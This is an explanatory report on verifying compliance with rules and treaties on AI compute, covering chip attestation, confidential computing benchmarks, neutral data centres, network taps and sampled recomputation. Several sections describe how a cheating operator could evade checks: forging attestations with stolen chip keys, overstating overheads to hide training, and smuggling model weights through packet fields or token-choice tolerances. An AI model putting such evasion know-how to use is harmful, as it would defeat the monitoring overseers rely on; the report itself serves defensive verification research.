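# Building the capacity to verify AI: what individuals, nonprofits, companies and states can do now

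## What AI verification is and what cannot yet be checked

AI verification is any process by which one party checks whether another is following agreed rules about building or using AI. The parties may be a company and its regulator, two rival companies, or two governments that have signed a treaty. Researchers call the party that wants to show its compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier, and a state in a treaty often has to be both.

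Most research on AI verification concerns compute, which means the specialised chips, and the data centres housing them, that developers use to train (create) AI models and run them to answer users' requests. Chips are physical, so an outsider can count them, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Chips also come from very few places. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

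Counting the chips in a data centre does not show what they compute. A treaty might well require the operator to declare that its chips only serve an approved model to users and train nothing. An inspector sent by the Verifier could count the servers, trace the cables and produce a good inventory. But the same chips can serve the approved model in the morning and train a forbidden one in the afternoon, and the racks look alike to someone standing beside them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, concludes that an inspector in the same room as a computer learns "essentially nothing" about its computations without an array of special tools.

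Observing a data centre from outside also reveals little about what it computes. Satellite images show roughly how big it is, but little about how it is used. Computing takes electricity, but a power meter records only the total. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) sets out how the operator can change what lies behind that total by controlling the workload, the number formats, the clock speeds and the idle states of the machines. The analysis has to assume that the declared work ran, because a meter cannot confirm it. Cold War inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by its neutron readings. Weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, give off no comparable signal, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) points out.

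### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

The operator could prove compliance by handing over all its code, training data, weights and users' requests, but no company would give these to a competitor, and no army would give them to an adversary. Information that proves compliance may also expose secrets or weaknesses, a problem called the transparency-security tradeoff. For example, a full list of where a country keeps its AI chips would help a Verifier check an agreement about chips, but it would also help anyone planning to attack those sites.

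The severity of the tradeoff varies a good deal. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the fullest study of what states could verify, Harack, Trager and colleagues say it depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond its result, and what the other side's spies already know. A check that yielded only "compliant" or "not compliant" might involve no tradeoff. *Proving the Negative*, an August 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, is more pessimistic. It argues that the difficulties make one another worse: limits on exposure leave doubt, better analysis of the evidence lets a Verifier infer things it was never meant to learn, and domestic opponents use the remaining doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

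Two existing techniques can partly provide the bare answer. One is a cryptographic commitment, in which the Prover runs data, such as the approved model's weights, through a one-way function and gives the Verifier the resulting short string. The string does not reveal the weights, but changing even one digit of them would produce a different string. Months later, the Prover can present the weights in a protected place, where the Verifier can check them against the string. The Prover therefore cannot substitute a more benign model without detection. However, the commitment does not establish that the chips ever used those weights. For that, the Verifier needs a trustworthy monitor inside or next to the machine.

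Attestation, a signed report from the hardware stating what code and settings it is running, is meant to supply one. It is part of confidential computing, a set of chip features that also hide data from the machine's operator during processing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's H100 chip. The manufacturer fuses secret keys into the chip, which checks the signature on its own firmware when it starts. The chip then issues reports, which a protected area of the server's main processor verifies. According to the same paper, attestation of AI workloads still needs research and development before regulators could rely on it. A Verifier who relies on the chip's signature is also trusting whoever made the chip, and Harack and colleagues note that nobody can inspect the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

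### Declared and undeclared compute

Even if the attestation worked perfectly on every chip in the building, the Verifier would still not know whether the operator had another building. "Train nothing" is a negative claim, which is hard to prove because a state can demonstrate a capability it has but not the absence of one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification of large-scale compute use, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months, into two tasks. The first is to check declared compute, the chips and workloads that the Prover has reported. The Verifier must establish that models and their outputs were produced as the Prover describes, and then that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. Checking those properties usually means running evaluations, which test what a model can do or what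 the data or code behind it contains. The second task is to rule out undeclared compute. The Verifier must account for all the work done in known data centres and make sure there is no hidden data centre, or large scattered collection of chips, that someone could use for a violation.

The data-centre claim raises four separate questions. Is the model answering users the approved one? Did the approved model pass the tests that approval was supposed to require? Did a training job run on spare capacity at night? Is there a second site? Good answers to three of these questions do not rule out a violation under the fourth.

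A known data centre can do only a limited amount of work, which helps the Verifier. For example, a site with 10,000 chips can supply at most 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. If the Verifier can confirm that serving the approved model took 6.9 million of them, at most 300,000, or about 4 per cent, are left for anything else. The more legitimate work the Verifier can account for, the smaller any secret project must be. But an operator might declare that the approved work needed more chip-hours than it did and use the difference for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore list as an open research problem how to estimate the most efficient way a given cluster could have run a given job. The calculation also covers only the chips the Verifier knows about.

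Baker and colleagues propose gathering evidence through six largely independent layers: security features built into AI chips, network taps that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. They think a full version of any one layer could be enough to verify compliance, and that several together would compensate for each other's faults.

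Some layers of verification are closer to ready than others. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need no new technology, and states could begin with them fairly soon, but it is less clear how well they would work against a determined government. Harack and colleagues point out that such a government can confine the forbidden work to a few loyal people or threaten their families, and they are willing to count on whistleblowers in open settings such as academic research but not in militaries or secret state projects. Chip features, taps and sensors do not depend on anyone's willingness to talk, but their engineering is unfinished, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will probably be able to get round them until research has made substantial progress.

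### What can be checked today

The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers it possible, now or in the near future, to verify how much compute a developer has, how the developer divides it between training and use, where the chips are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed a declared procedure for safety tests. It is harder to verify what goes on inside a model, since even its developers often cannot establish this reliably.

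Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers confidential computing probably good enough for ordinary commercial models, but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. More generally, a verification tool may be adequate for a company that wants to reassure its customers but useless between two rival powers, because its designers never meant it to withstand an attack by a state.

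The newest AI verification tool is an advance, but it proves mathematically only that one specific model generated one specific reply. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released the tool, a prototype called FlashProve, in November 2026 after building it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on a model with 400 billion parameters. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (roughly, word fragments) was about 19 megabytes, and checking it took about 17 seconds. Producing proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

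For the data-centre claim, an operator could now prove that a particular answer came from the approved model. The overhead makes this feasible for a small share of its traffic but hardly for all of it. The proof also wouldn't show what the chips were doing the rest of the day, so the "train nothing" part of the claim still couldn't be verified. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes the company as saying only that such proofs "could contribute to a toolkit" for checking limits on the pace of AI development.

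### What five years of effort might change

Harack and colleagues sorted possible international agreements into five families. For each family, they judged whether states could verify an agreement if it took effect today and whether they could do so after five years of serious effort.

| Family | Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
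| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Work jointly towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Set rules for computation in data centres | No | Yes |
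| Regulate | Set rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" are that a state will send knowledge or chips abroad only if it can tolerate the risk of misuse, and better technology would help only a little with that. Pooling is easy because a joint institution normally shows its members how it uses their contributions.

Most verification research aims to improve what can be checked in the row on data-centre computation, which is where the data-centre claim belongs. Research is making hardly any progress on verifying AI in weapons. Almost any detail of a weapon's design can help an enemy plan countermeasures, so states will resist inspection of the hardware. The Verifier would also have to establish both that a model obeys the rules and that the same model is inside the device. Harack and colleagues describe a speculative way of binding a model to its device,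 but it would rule out software updates, which armies are unlikely to give up.

They also give shorter timescales for data centres. A "crash program" covering a small number of key sites might take about one year, and a sturdier system covering more of the world's compute might take between one and three years of intense effort. These estimates are judgements based on a reading of the literature and informal conversations across several disciplines. Nobody has built such a system and timed the work.

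Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed the worst on several technical points. For instance, they assumed that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so watching only the giant ones would not be enough. But both of their main designs need a neutral data centre, which the parties would build and watch jointly, and where checks would run on secret data that neither could take away. They concede that it is not yet clear whether anyone can build one. Experts consulted by the UN panel disagreed widely about hardware-based verification that would be useful between states. Their estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for production at scale, to "total impossibility".

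Moreover, the one to three years start when the intense effort starts. In April 2026, Harack still wrote that a fuller system would need "a few years" of research, engineering and policymaking.

### Why the work has to begin before anyone needs it

A government may decide it wants an agreement within weeks of an accident or an alarming test result, but the tools to verify one take longer to develop. Harack and colleagues expect it to take several years for a new security feature in AI chips to be designed, adopted by chipmakers, manufactured, and present in a meaningful share of the chips in use. They think devices attached outside the chip could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, though how well these would perform at scale is an open question.

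In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found that no verification technology was mature. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had by then asked Washington to help develop the means to "pace" AI development. IFP concluded that a reliable international agreement reached now would probably need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. A Verifier that cannot tell serving from training can be sure there is no training only if the machines are off, which also shuts down the approved model. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert dated 1 December, likewise describes verification tools as what would let the data centres turn back on.

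IFP estimates that "barely 50" people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and calls even that count optimistic. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that AI safety as a whole had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 of them in technical work. The two estimates come from different years and use different methods, so the comparison is rough. A few dozen newcomers would make a visible difference in a field as small as verification.

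The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that individuals, nonprofits, companies and states can all act now so that more can be verified later. Only some of these actions fit a company's incentives. A firm that sells AI services has a reason to make them demonstrably trustworthy, but much less reason to reach the level of security that states expect of an arms control agreement. The table lists the main actions, most of them proposed by Harack and colleagues or by IFP, and the actors best placed to take them.

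| Action | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| Test and strengthen confidential computing; plan a neutral data centre | Researchers, chipmakers, AI companies, states |
| Develop network taps and ways to re-run samples of declared work | Researchers, nonprofits, companies |
| Write open tests, and tests that check other tests | Any institution |
| Write test suites and keep part of them secret | States |
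| Set common standards and fit domestic rules to them | States, with support from companies |
| Keep track of AI chips | States, alone or together |
| Build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites | States |
| Pay for prototypes, test clusters, prizes and bug bounties | States, philanthropies, companies |
| Look for flaws in proposed systems | Individuals, research teams, companies, intelligence agencies |
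| Hold technical discussions across borders | Academics and civil society, where states make room for them |

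## Strengthening confidential computing and planning a neutral data centre

Companies already sell confidential computing, which is unusual for a verification tool. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin families of AI chips. Businesses normally use confidential computing to process sensitive data on a cloud firm's machines without letting the firm read it. For rival states to rely on it, the chips would have to produce evidence that a hostile government could not fake, and both sides would need a place to examine that evidence without learning each other's secrets. That means testing and hardening the chips and the buildings around them, and planning a neutral data centre.

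### One session, step by step

Suppose the operator making the data-centre claim wants to show that one of its servers runs only the approved model. The session depends on the secret key inside each GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work. Once the GPU has checked the signature on its firmware (its lowest-level software), the hardware blocks changes to that firmware until the next restart. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the server also needs a suitable Intel or AMD processor. This processor isolates a region of memory, called a confidential virtual machine, and encrypts it with keys that the operator's system software never holds.

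The operator loads its serving program into this region. As the program loads, the processor measures it by running it through a one-way function, like the one used in a cryptographic commitment, and recording the short string that results. The processor signs a report containing this measurement, and the GPU signs another about its own state. Both reports go to the Verifier, who may be on another continent.

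The Verifier needs known-good values to compare the reports with. Nvidia runs a service that checks the signed evidence against such values for its hardware and firmware. For the operator's serving program, the Verifier has to read the code beforehand and work out what string the report should contain, because a genuine attestation proves very little if nobody has read the program.

If everything matches, the model's owner sends the decryption key into the protected region. The weights, the users' requests and the answers then stay protected as they pass between the processor and the GPU, and from one GPU to another. When the program finishes, it releases its result. Harack and colleagues propose that it also release commitments to its input and output data, so the Verifier learns that a known program ran on a model matching the approved one, without seeing the weights. The same steps let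 an outside tester run a secret test on a secret model.

Attestation usually happens once, when the machine starts. The operator could pass it, then restart the server in ordinary mode and train a forbidden model. To catch this, Harack and colleagues suggest that every few seconds the Verifier send the chip a challenge that can be answered only with the chip's secret key. If a server stopped answering, someone would have to inspect it in person, because AI chips often break and a missed answer alone would not prove cheating.

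### What the Verifier still takes on trust

The Verifier has to trust that the chip's designer left no hidden way to extract the key or sign a false report, and that the factory built the chip to specification.

Testing the finished chips does not settle this. The known way to see all of an advanced chip's dozens of layers is to photograph each layer and strip it off to expose the next, which destroys the chip. Harack and colleagues add that there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical. A state could therefore take apart dozens of chips, find nothing wrong, and still know little about those in the racks. Random dissection would help if cheating required many altered chips, but not much if one were enough, for instance because it shared unencrypted data with hundreds of others.

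How serious this is depends on who is checking whom. A Chinese Verifier relying on Nvidia's signature would be trusting an American company's word about an American data centre. An American Verifier would have the same problem with a chip from Huawei. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for any scheme that depends on features inside the chip.

The Verifier also has to trust whoever has custody of the machine. In the data-centre claim, the Prover has custody and also has the strongest motive to tamper with the machine.

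### What the protection costs in speed

Three benchmarks from the summer of 2026 suggest that speed is no longer a good reason to leave confidential mode off. The most detailed is *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* by Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work at the company Confidential.ai. They ran the same jobs on one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, first with confidential mode on and then with it off.

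| Job | Loss of speed in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Serving a model on one chip, with well-configured software | Under 1% |
| Serving a model on four chips, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Serving a model on eight chips, well configured | About 3% |
| Serving with unmodified standard software | 30–40% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

The GPU's arithmetic runs about as fast as before, and the delay comes from communication. Each instruction that the main processor sends to the GPU passes through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In a simulated step of text generation with about 181 such instructions, sending them one at a time made the step take 2.4 times as long in confidential mode as outside it. Bundling them into one package cut this to 1.04 times. Bundling does not remove the delay from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which accounts for the whole slowdown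 in training.

Results on older chips are similar. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable gap in throughput between running with confidential mode on and off, although a larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when it was on. On the H200, *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the penalty shrank as inputs grew longer and the chip handled more of them at once.

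The wide spread in Asad and Grunseid's results creates a problem for anyone counting chip-hours. At the site with 10,000 chips and 7.2 million chip-hours a month, the operator could blame confidential mode for a 30 per cent loss of speed when well-configured software would lose 3 per cent. That would free about two million chip-hours a month for something else. A dispute over the slowdown would probably be harder to settle from inside the machine, because confidential mode switches off some of the chip's detailed timing and profiling tools, which could leak protected data. A Verifier would want to agree the software configuration and its expected slowdown before the counting starts.

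### Why protection built for customers may fail against a state

Asad and Grunseid assumed the system was secure and measured only its overhead. That assumption is much more doubtful when the attacker is a government.

Commercial confidential computing protects a customer's data from the firm that runs the machines. A cloud firm caught reading its customers' data would lose its business, and it seldom has a reason to take a server apart. A state that wants to cheat on a treaty may own the building, employ the technicians and study a chip in a laboratory for months. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have already defeated current versions.

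A successful attack could expose the data, which would harm their owner. It could also let the attacker forge attestations. Forged attestations may be worse for a Verifier than no attestations, because a report signed with a stolen key looks exactly like a genuine one. The operator could train a model while sending validly signed reports that the approved model was answering questions.

Harack and colleagues know of no civilian AI data centre that experts believe could withstand a serious attack by a state skilled in cyber operations. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that the data centres now being built are not on track to withstand such an attack. It adds that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some can only be included then. Companies are already building, so part of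 the work is telling them which features to include.

### How to make it stronger

**Independent testing.** Harack and colleagues list resistance to extremely sophisticated attacks first among their research needs. Outside researchers can do some of the testing on machines they buy or rent, but a thorough test requires the chipmaker's design documents and permission to break expensive hardware. In July 2026 NIST, the American standards institute, published a draft analysis of threats and security gaps in AI data centres that testers can use as a common starting point.

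**Better hardware roots of trust.** The root of trust is the part of the chip that holds the key and is used to verify everything else. Baker and colleagues want open designs that anyone can examine, which chipmakers would then build into their leading products. They also say that nobody has solved how to check whether a scan of a chip's layout matches its published design. IFP thinks chipmakers could vastly improve the verification features they already ship.

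Another approach is to have an older, simpler chip monitor the AI chip, so that verification doesn't rely on the AI chip itself. Older chips are too slow to train a frontier model, but their features are much larger, so inspectors can image them reliably. In a proposed design called FlexHEG, a small "guarantee processor" shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and monitors all the instructions and data going in and out. This could also work for AI chips that have no verification features of their own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip down.

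**Tamper-evident enclosures.** A determined government with enough time could probably get into any box, so a more realistic goal is a box that nobody can open without leaving a trace. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that this is the right standard, by analogy with the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Some versions are very simple, such as the adhesive glitter that Harack and colleagues mention. It dries in a pattern that is hard to copy, so an inspector can photograph it and compare it with the photograph on the next visit.

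**Inspection and continuous monitoring.** Inspectors would do most of their work at the start, checking that the building matches its plans and that the racks hold only the declared equipment. They would return when the operator replaced parts, when the Verifier demanded a visit, and sometimes at random. These visits should reveal few secrets, since a person walking through a data centre sees little besides the layout and the cabling. However, inspecting all of the world's millions of AI chips in detail at short intervals would be impossible.

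Between visits, cameras, microphones, infrared detectors and accelerometers could show whether anyone had touched the machines, without revealing what the machines were computing. Harack and colleagues think that such sensors, if implemented properly, would not harm the Prover's security at all. That depends on choosing the sensors carefully, because very fine-grained power readings can leak data even from a chip in confidential mode. Someone could also hide a small transmitter in a replacement part, so every delivery would need watching.

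**Code proved correct.** Both sides would have to rely on the software that runs the checks, and people reading it line by line can miss mistakes. A machine-checked proof shows that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, and a small, well-understood program can check the proof. Such proofs can take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

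A treaty would need a proof that the checking program releases only its verdict, whatever data either side feeds it. The proof would also assume that the chip executes the program faithfully, so the factory problem would remain. But the two sides could keep the checking program short, which would limit the work of writing the proof. Each government could then run the proof checker on its own machines, without trusting its rival or whoever wrote the proof.

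**Replaceable cryptography.** Someone who broke the signature algorithm could forge attestations without touching the chip, so attestation schemes must be able to change algorithms. Harack and colleagues expect that individual algorithms will have to be replaced because of quantum computers, at a cost that is small compared with that of running AI. For commitments, they also suggest using several one-way functions in parallel, so that a forger would have to break all of them.

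### The neutral data centre

Even with perfect attestation, the two sides would need somewhere to examine the Prover's data. The Verifier would expose its secret tests if they used the Prover's building, and might doubt the results, while the Prover would be handing its model to a rival if they used the Verifier's. A jointly built neutral data centre would avoid both problems. Harack and colleagues would put it in a country not closely aligned with either side, under the control of a third state or an international institution.

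For the data-centre claim, it might work as follows. During the month, the operator's servers produce commitments to the model they ran and the work they did, and the Verifier keeps these commitments. The operator then encrypts the model and its records and sends them to the neutral site on physical drives. The decryption keys travel separately, in a form that only one particular machine there can use. The Verifier sends its tests under the same protection.

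The machines inside decrypt the operator's files, calculate their strings and compare them with the commitments. If the strings match, the machines check the real data with programs that both sides have reviewed. They then send out the verdict and delete everything else. A facility like this would also be useful if the evidence came from network taps instead of chips, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) relies on one.

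Normally, nothing would enter or leave the data centre unless both sides agreed, and both would monitor the building through sensors and inspections. The host country could always seize the building by force, so each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every device with memory without asking the other.

Shared custody removes much of the opportunity for physical attack, because neither government could take a server to a laboratory. It does not show whether the chips were already compromised when they arrived. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a partial remedy, which is to repeat the calculations on several kinds of trusted hardware so that a hidden flaw in one supplier's chips would be less likely to determine the verdict.

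#### What nobody has solved

The safest facility would have an air gap, meaning no connection to the outside world. But both governments want to monitor it continuously, which requires information to leave the facility. If the monitoring equipment also sits behind the air gap, someone has to check that nobody has tampered with it. A wired facility avoids this problem by permitting certain outgoing signals, but each signal could be used to smuggle out data.

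Some checks may also need human judgement, but assessors can't be made to forget what they see. Harack and colleagues consider having assessors look at the data and send out only a yes or no for each question, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from far outside. The assessors might then agree not to work for any state or major AI company for some years. To protect the most sensitive secrets, they might have to live in isolation, but Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most cases.

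They believe construction could plausibly start immediately. But they also wrote in 2025 that the main security problems had no publicly known robust solutions, and that letting two rivals inspect the building would make these problems harder. Their main designs depend on such a facility, so a plan detailed enough for engineers to search for flaws would be valuable even if it showed that the idea does not work.

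#### What one might cost

The closest available cost estimate is for a different kind of facility. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), by the American research organisation RAND, describes a data centre for running finished AI models at Security Level 5, protected against the most advanced state attackers. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connected by one-way data links with formally verified protocols. RAND thinks one could be built today with proven technology. IFP quotes RAND's cost estimates as $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for an enterprise-scale version.

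RAND's highly secure facility would be national rather than jointly run, so its owner could choose the staff, pick the suppliers and keep everyone else out. A neutral data centre would have to withstand attacks by one of its owners, who would have inspectors inside and detailed knowledge of the design. This difference largely explains why RAND calls its facility buildable while Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre as an open problem.

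IFP sees a conflict between security and verifiability, because equipment that lets outsiders verify what a cluster does can also give attackers new ways in. It recommends a separate pilot of a fully verifiable data centre. RAND's figures are still a useful rough guide to the cost of strong security, but they exclude the added cost of a second government's inspections, monitors and duplicate hardware. RAND's design also involves fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. A site that only runs agreed checks could probably operate under the same restrictions.

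### Adding new functions to chips

A more ambitious option is to build verification into the AI chip from the start, for instance with a meter that counts the calculations it performs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs. The first scatters small security blocks across the chip, each tracking an allowance that runs down as the chip works. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an Nvidia H100. The second, FlexHEG, would put the meter in its guarantee processor. The third and cheapest adapts counters already in the H100, but Nvidia designed these for debugging and firmware can access them, so they are the easiest to cheat.

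The paper suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules, where the operator is cooperative, and sealed guarantee processors where the stakes are higher. None of the metering designs has a working prototype.

The time needed is a serious obstacle. According to an estimate the paper cites, leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such functions, and getting enough of the new chips into use would take about four more years. If a firm started in January 2027, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035, and older chips without meters would still be running.

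The work might also need the help of Nvidia, Huawei and other leading firms, which closely guard their chip designs. Each government would then want proof that the other side's new circuit was not also a spying device or a hidden off switch, which again raises the problem of inspecting a finished chip. Testing existing confidential computing, sealing and monitoring the servers, and planning a neutral site can all begin without a new generation of chips.

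## Recording network traffic and re-running samples of the work

A verifier that does not trust the chips in a data centre can monitor the network cables instead. Devices called network taps record a cryptographic fingerprint of the traffic, and the parties later rerun a random sample of the work to check whether the results match, a step called recomputation. This approach does not depend on the AI chips to produce accurate reports of their own activity, so it could work with chips already installed, whoever made them.

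Taps are ordinary equipment. MIRI notes that Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic. A stock exchange trusts its own taps, but in a treaty the Prover would worry that the tap could be used to steal its secrets, and the Verifier that the Prover had tampered with it.

### One block of work, step by step

Suppose the operator making the data-centre claim receives an encrypted request from a user. A gateway at the edge of the data centre decrypts it and passes it to a server running the approved model. A tap on the cable between the gateway and the server commits to the passing data and sends the Verifier only the resulting short strings. The reply passes the same tap on its way out. The operator keeps a full copy of the traffic and declares that the strings cover one request, which the approved model answered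 with the settings the operator lists. The request and its reply make up one block.

At the end of the month, the Verifier picks some blocks at random. It already holds the strings by then, so the operator can't do honest work only where it expects a check. The operator sends the chosen blocks and the model into a sealed cluster. The cluster recalculates the strings to check whether the operator has altered its records, then reruns the request on the approved model. Only "match" or "mismatch" leaves the cluster.

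The sealed cluster could be in a neutral data centre, but MIRI would put it inside the Prover's building so that confidential data never leaves the premises. It might fill only three racks: one that the Prover trusts, one that the Verifier trusts and one from a third party. All three would receive the same data, and nothing would come out unless their results agreed.

Running a large model takes a powerful chip, which is hard to secure. MIRI's solution is to have a small, simple computer supervise an ordinary AI chip. The small computer gives the chip the user's request but withholds the operator's reply, so a compromised chip can't copy the reply and must compute it itself.

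The parties also need a tap that both can accept. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a passive splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything the tap sends to the Verifier. The Prover recalculates the strings from its own records and confirms that nothing else is leaving. The simplest splitters are glass fibres fused together, which both sides can inspect under a microscope and which have no circuits in which to hide anything.

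The device must also stop the Prover from hiding messages in ordinary traffic. Every packet has fields with more or less arbitrary values, such as port numbers, which the Prover could use to encode secret data. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers. If one side chose those numbers alone, it could hide messages in them, so each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two. The device also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries very little information.

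### How many blocks to re-run

Suppose the operator secretly used part of the site for training and hid this by inventing requests and answering them with a much smaller model. If a fraction f of the blocks is false and the parties re-run a sample of n blocks, the chance of catching at least one false block is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the site with 10,000 chips, assuming that every block takes about the same amount of work.

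| Share of blocks that are false | Equivalent in chips running all month | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 29,956 |

The number of blocks that must be re-run hardly depends on the total. Re-running 2,995 is enough to catch cheating in 0.1 per cent of blocks, whether the operator declared a million or a billion, so the sample is a small share of a busy site's work. MIRI wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10 per cent of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

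Repeated checks also increase the chance of detection. An operator that falsified only 0.01 per cent of its blocks would have a 26 per cent chance of being caught in a month with 2,995 re-runs, and a 97 per cent chance over a year at that rate. The Verifier could also recheck old strings with better software, as long as the agreement obliges the operator to keep the data. In arguing for sampling, MIRI assumes that a government cheating on a treaty wants to keep it secret, so even one detection would be damaging.

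### When honest work fails to match

The formula assumes that every false block fails when re-run and that no honest block does. In practice, honest blocks sometimes fail because chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely next token, and produced 80 different replies.

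Suppose that 0.1 per cent of honest blocks fail to match. An honest operator would then have about three mismatches in 2,995 checks, so a single mismatch would no longer prove cheating. An operator that had falsified 0.1 per cent of its blocks would have about six. These results are too close to tell apart reliably, since an honest operator would have six or more mismatches in about one month out of twelve. With 30,000 checks, the honest operator would have about 30 and the dishonest one about 60, which is a clear difference. Even this small amount of noise therefore requires about ten times as many re-runs.

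MIRI warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the Verifier treated every technical fault as a violation, and that cheats would have less to fear if they could blame every mismatch on a fault. It wants the parties to measure the usual rate of false alarms before deployment and agree on a procedure for investigating mismatches.

#### Removing the noise

A re-run can match the original results to the last digit if it uses the same hardware, software and grouping of requests. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that makes a frontier model's calculations reproducible, apparently with little loss of speed. The operator would have to log how it grouped requests and which software versions it used. The sealed cluster would need either the same type of chip or a program that imitates it exactly.

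#### Setting a tolerance

Where exact reproduction is impractical, the Verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept. DiFR is a method for doing this. A language model scores every candidate for the next token, and the software typically adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total. A Verifier that knows the seed, the number from which the software generated the noise, can add the same noise. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 per cent of tokens then matched.

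When a token differs, DiFR measures how far the operator's token fell short of the one the Verifier would have chosen. For example, the Verifier's token might have a total of 12.40 and the operator's 12.38. Rounding could explain that gap of 0.02, but probably not a gap of 3. DiFR caps very large gaps and averages the results over many tokens.

To set the threshold, the Verifier first runs the approved model on trusted machines, in every configuration it would accept, and records the scores. It then flags any batch whose score falls outside the range of those scores. The check takes less computation than the original work, because a chip can process a finished text about three to five times as fast as it can generate one.

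Karvonen and colleagues tested whether DiFR could detect a model with its weights compressed to 4 bits, which a provider might use to save money. With 300 tokens, a randomly chosen batch from the compressed model scored worse than one from the uncompressed model more than 99.9 per cent of the time. They also tried a wrong seed, a compressed cache and a slightly higher "temperature", which makes the choice of tokens more random. On a model with 8 billion parameters, and with false alarms held to 1 per cent, DiFR reliably caught all four deviations within a few thousand tokens.

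It did less well on a model with 30 billion parameters when the honest runs came from two types of GPU. Accepting both types widened the range of normal scores, which made the small change in temperature hard to detect. When the provider and the Verifier used the same H200 setup, the results were about as good as for the smaller model. A treaty Verifier would therefore want the sealed cluster to match the operator's hardware closely.

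A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent may be acceptable to a customer checking a supplier, but it would produce about 30 false alarms over 2,995 batches, so a treaty would need longer batches or a stricter threshold.

A variant called Activation-DiFR compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations and can detect the 4-bit model from only two tokens. But a fingerprint shows only that the model processed a text, not that the model wrote it. An operator could write any text, including smuggled data, and then produce a valid fingerprint, so the Verifier would still have to check the choice of tokens.

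#### What a tolerance lets through

Any tolerance gives the operator some choice between acceptable tokens, which it can use to send hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would get past a check with a shared seed. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per token, the site with 10,000 chips would need about 46 days. Both figures assume the worst case, in which every chip runs at full capacity and the operator controls all the replies. Even so, Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest leak left in their design.

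### Power, memory and limits on outgoing data

A tap at the edge of a data centre makes it harder to get a secretly trained model out, but does not stop the training inside. Three further measures could make the training itself harder to do or easier to notice.

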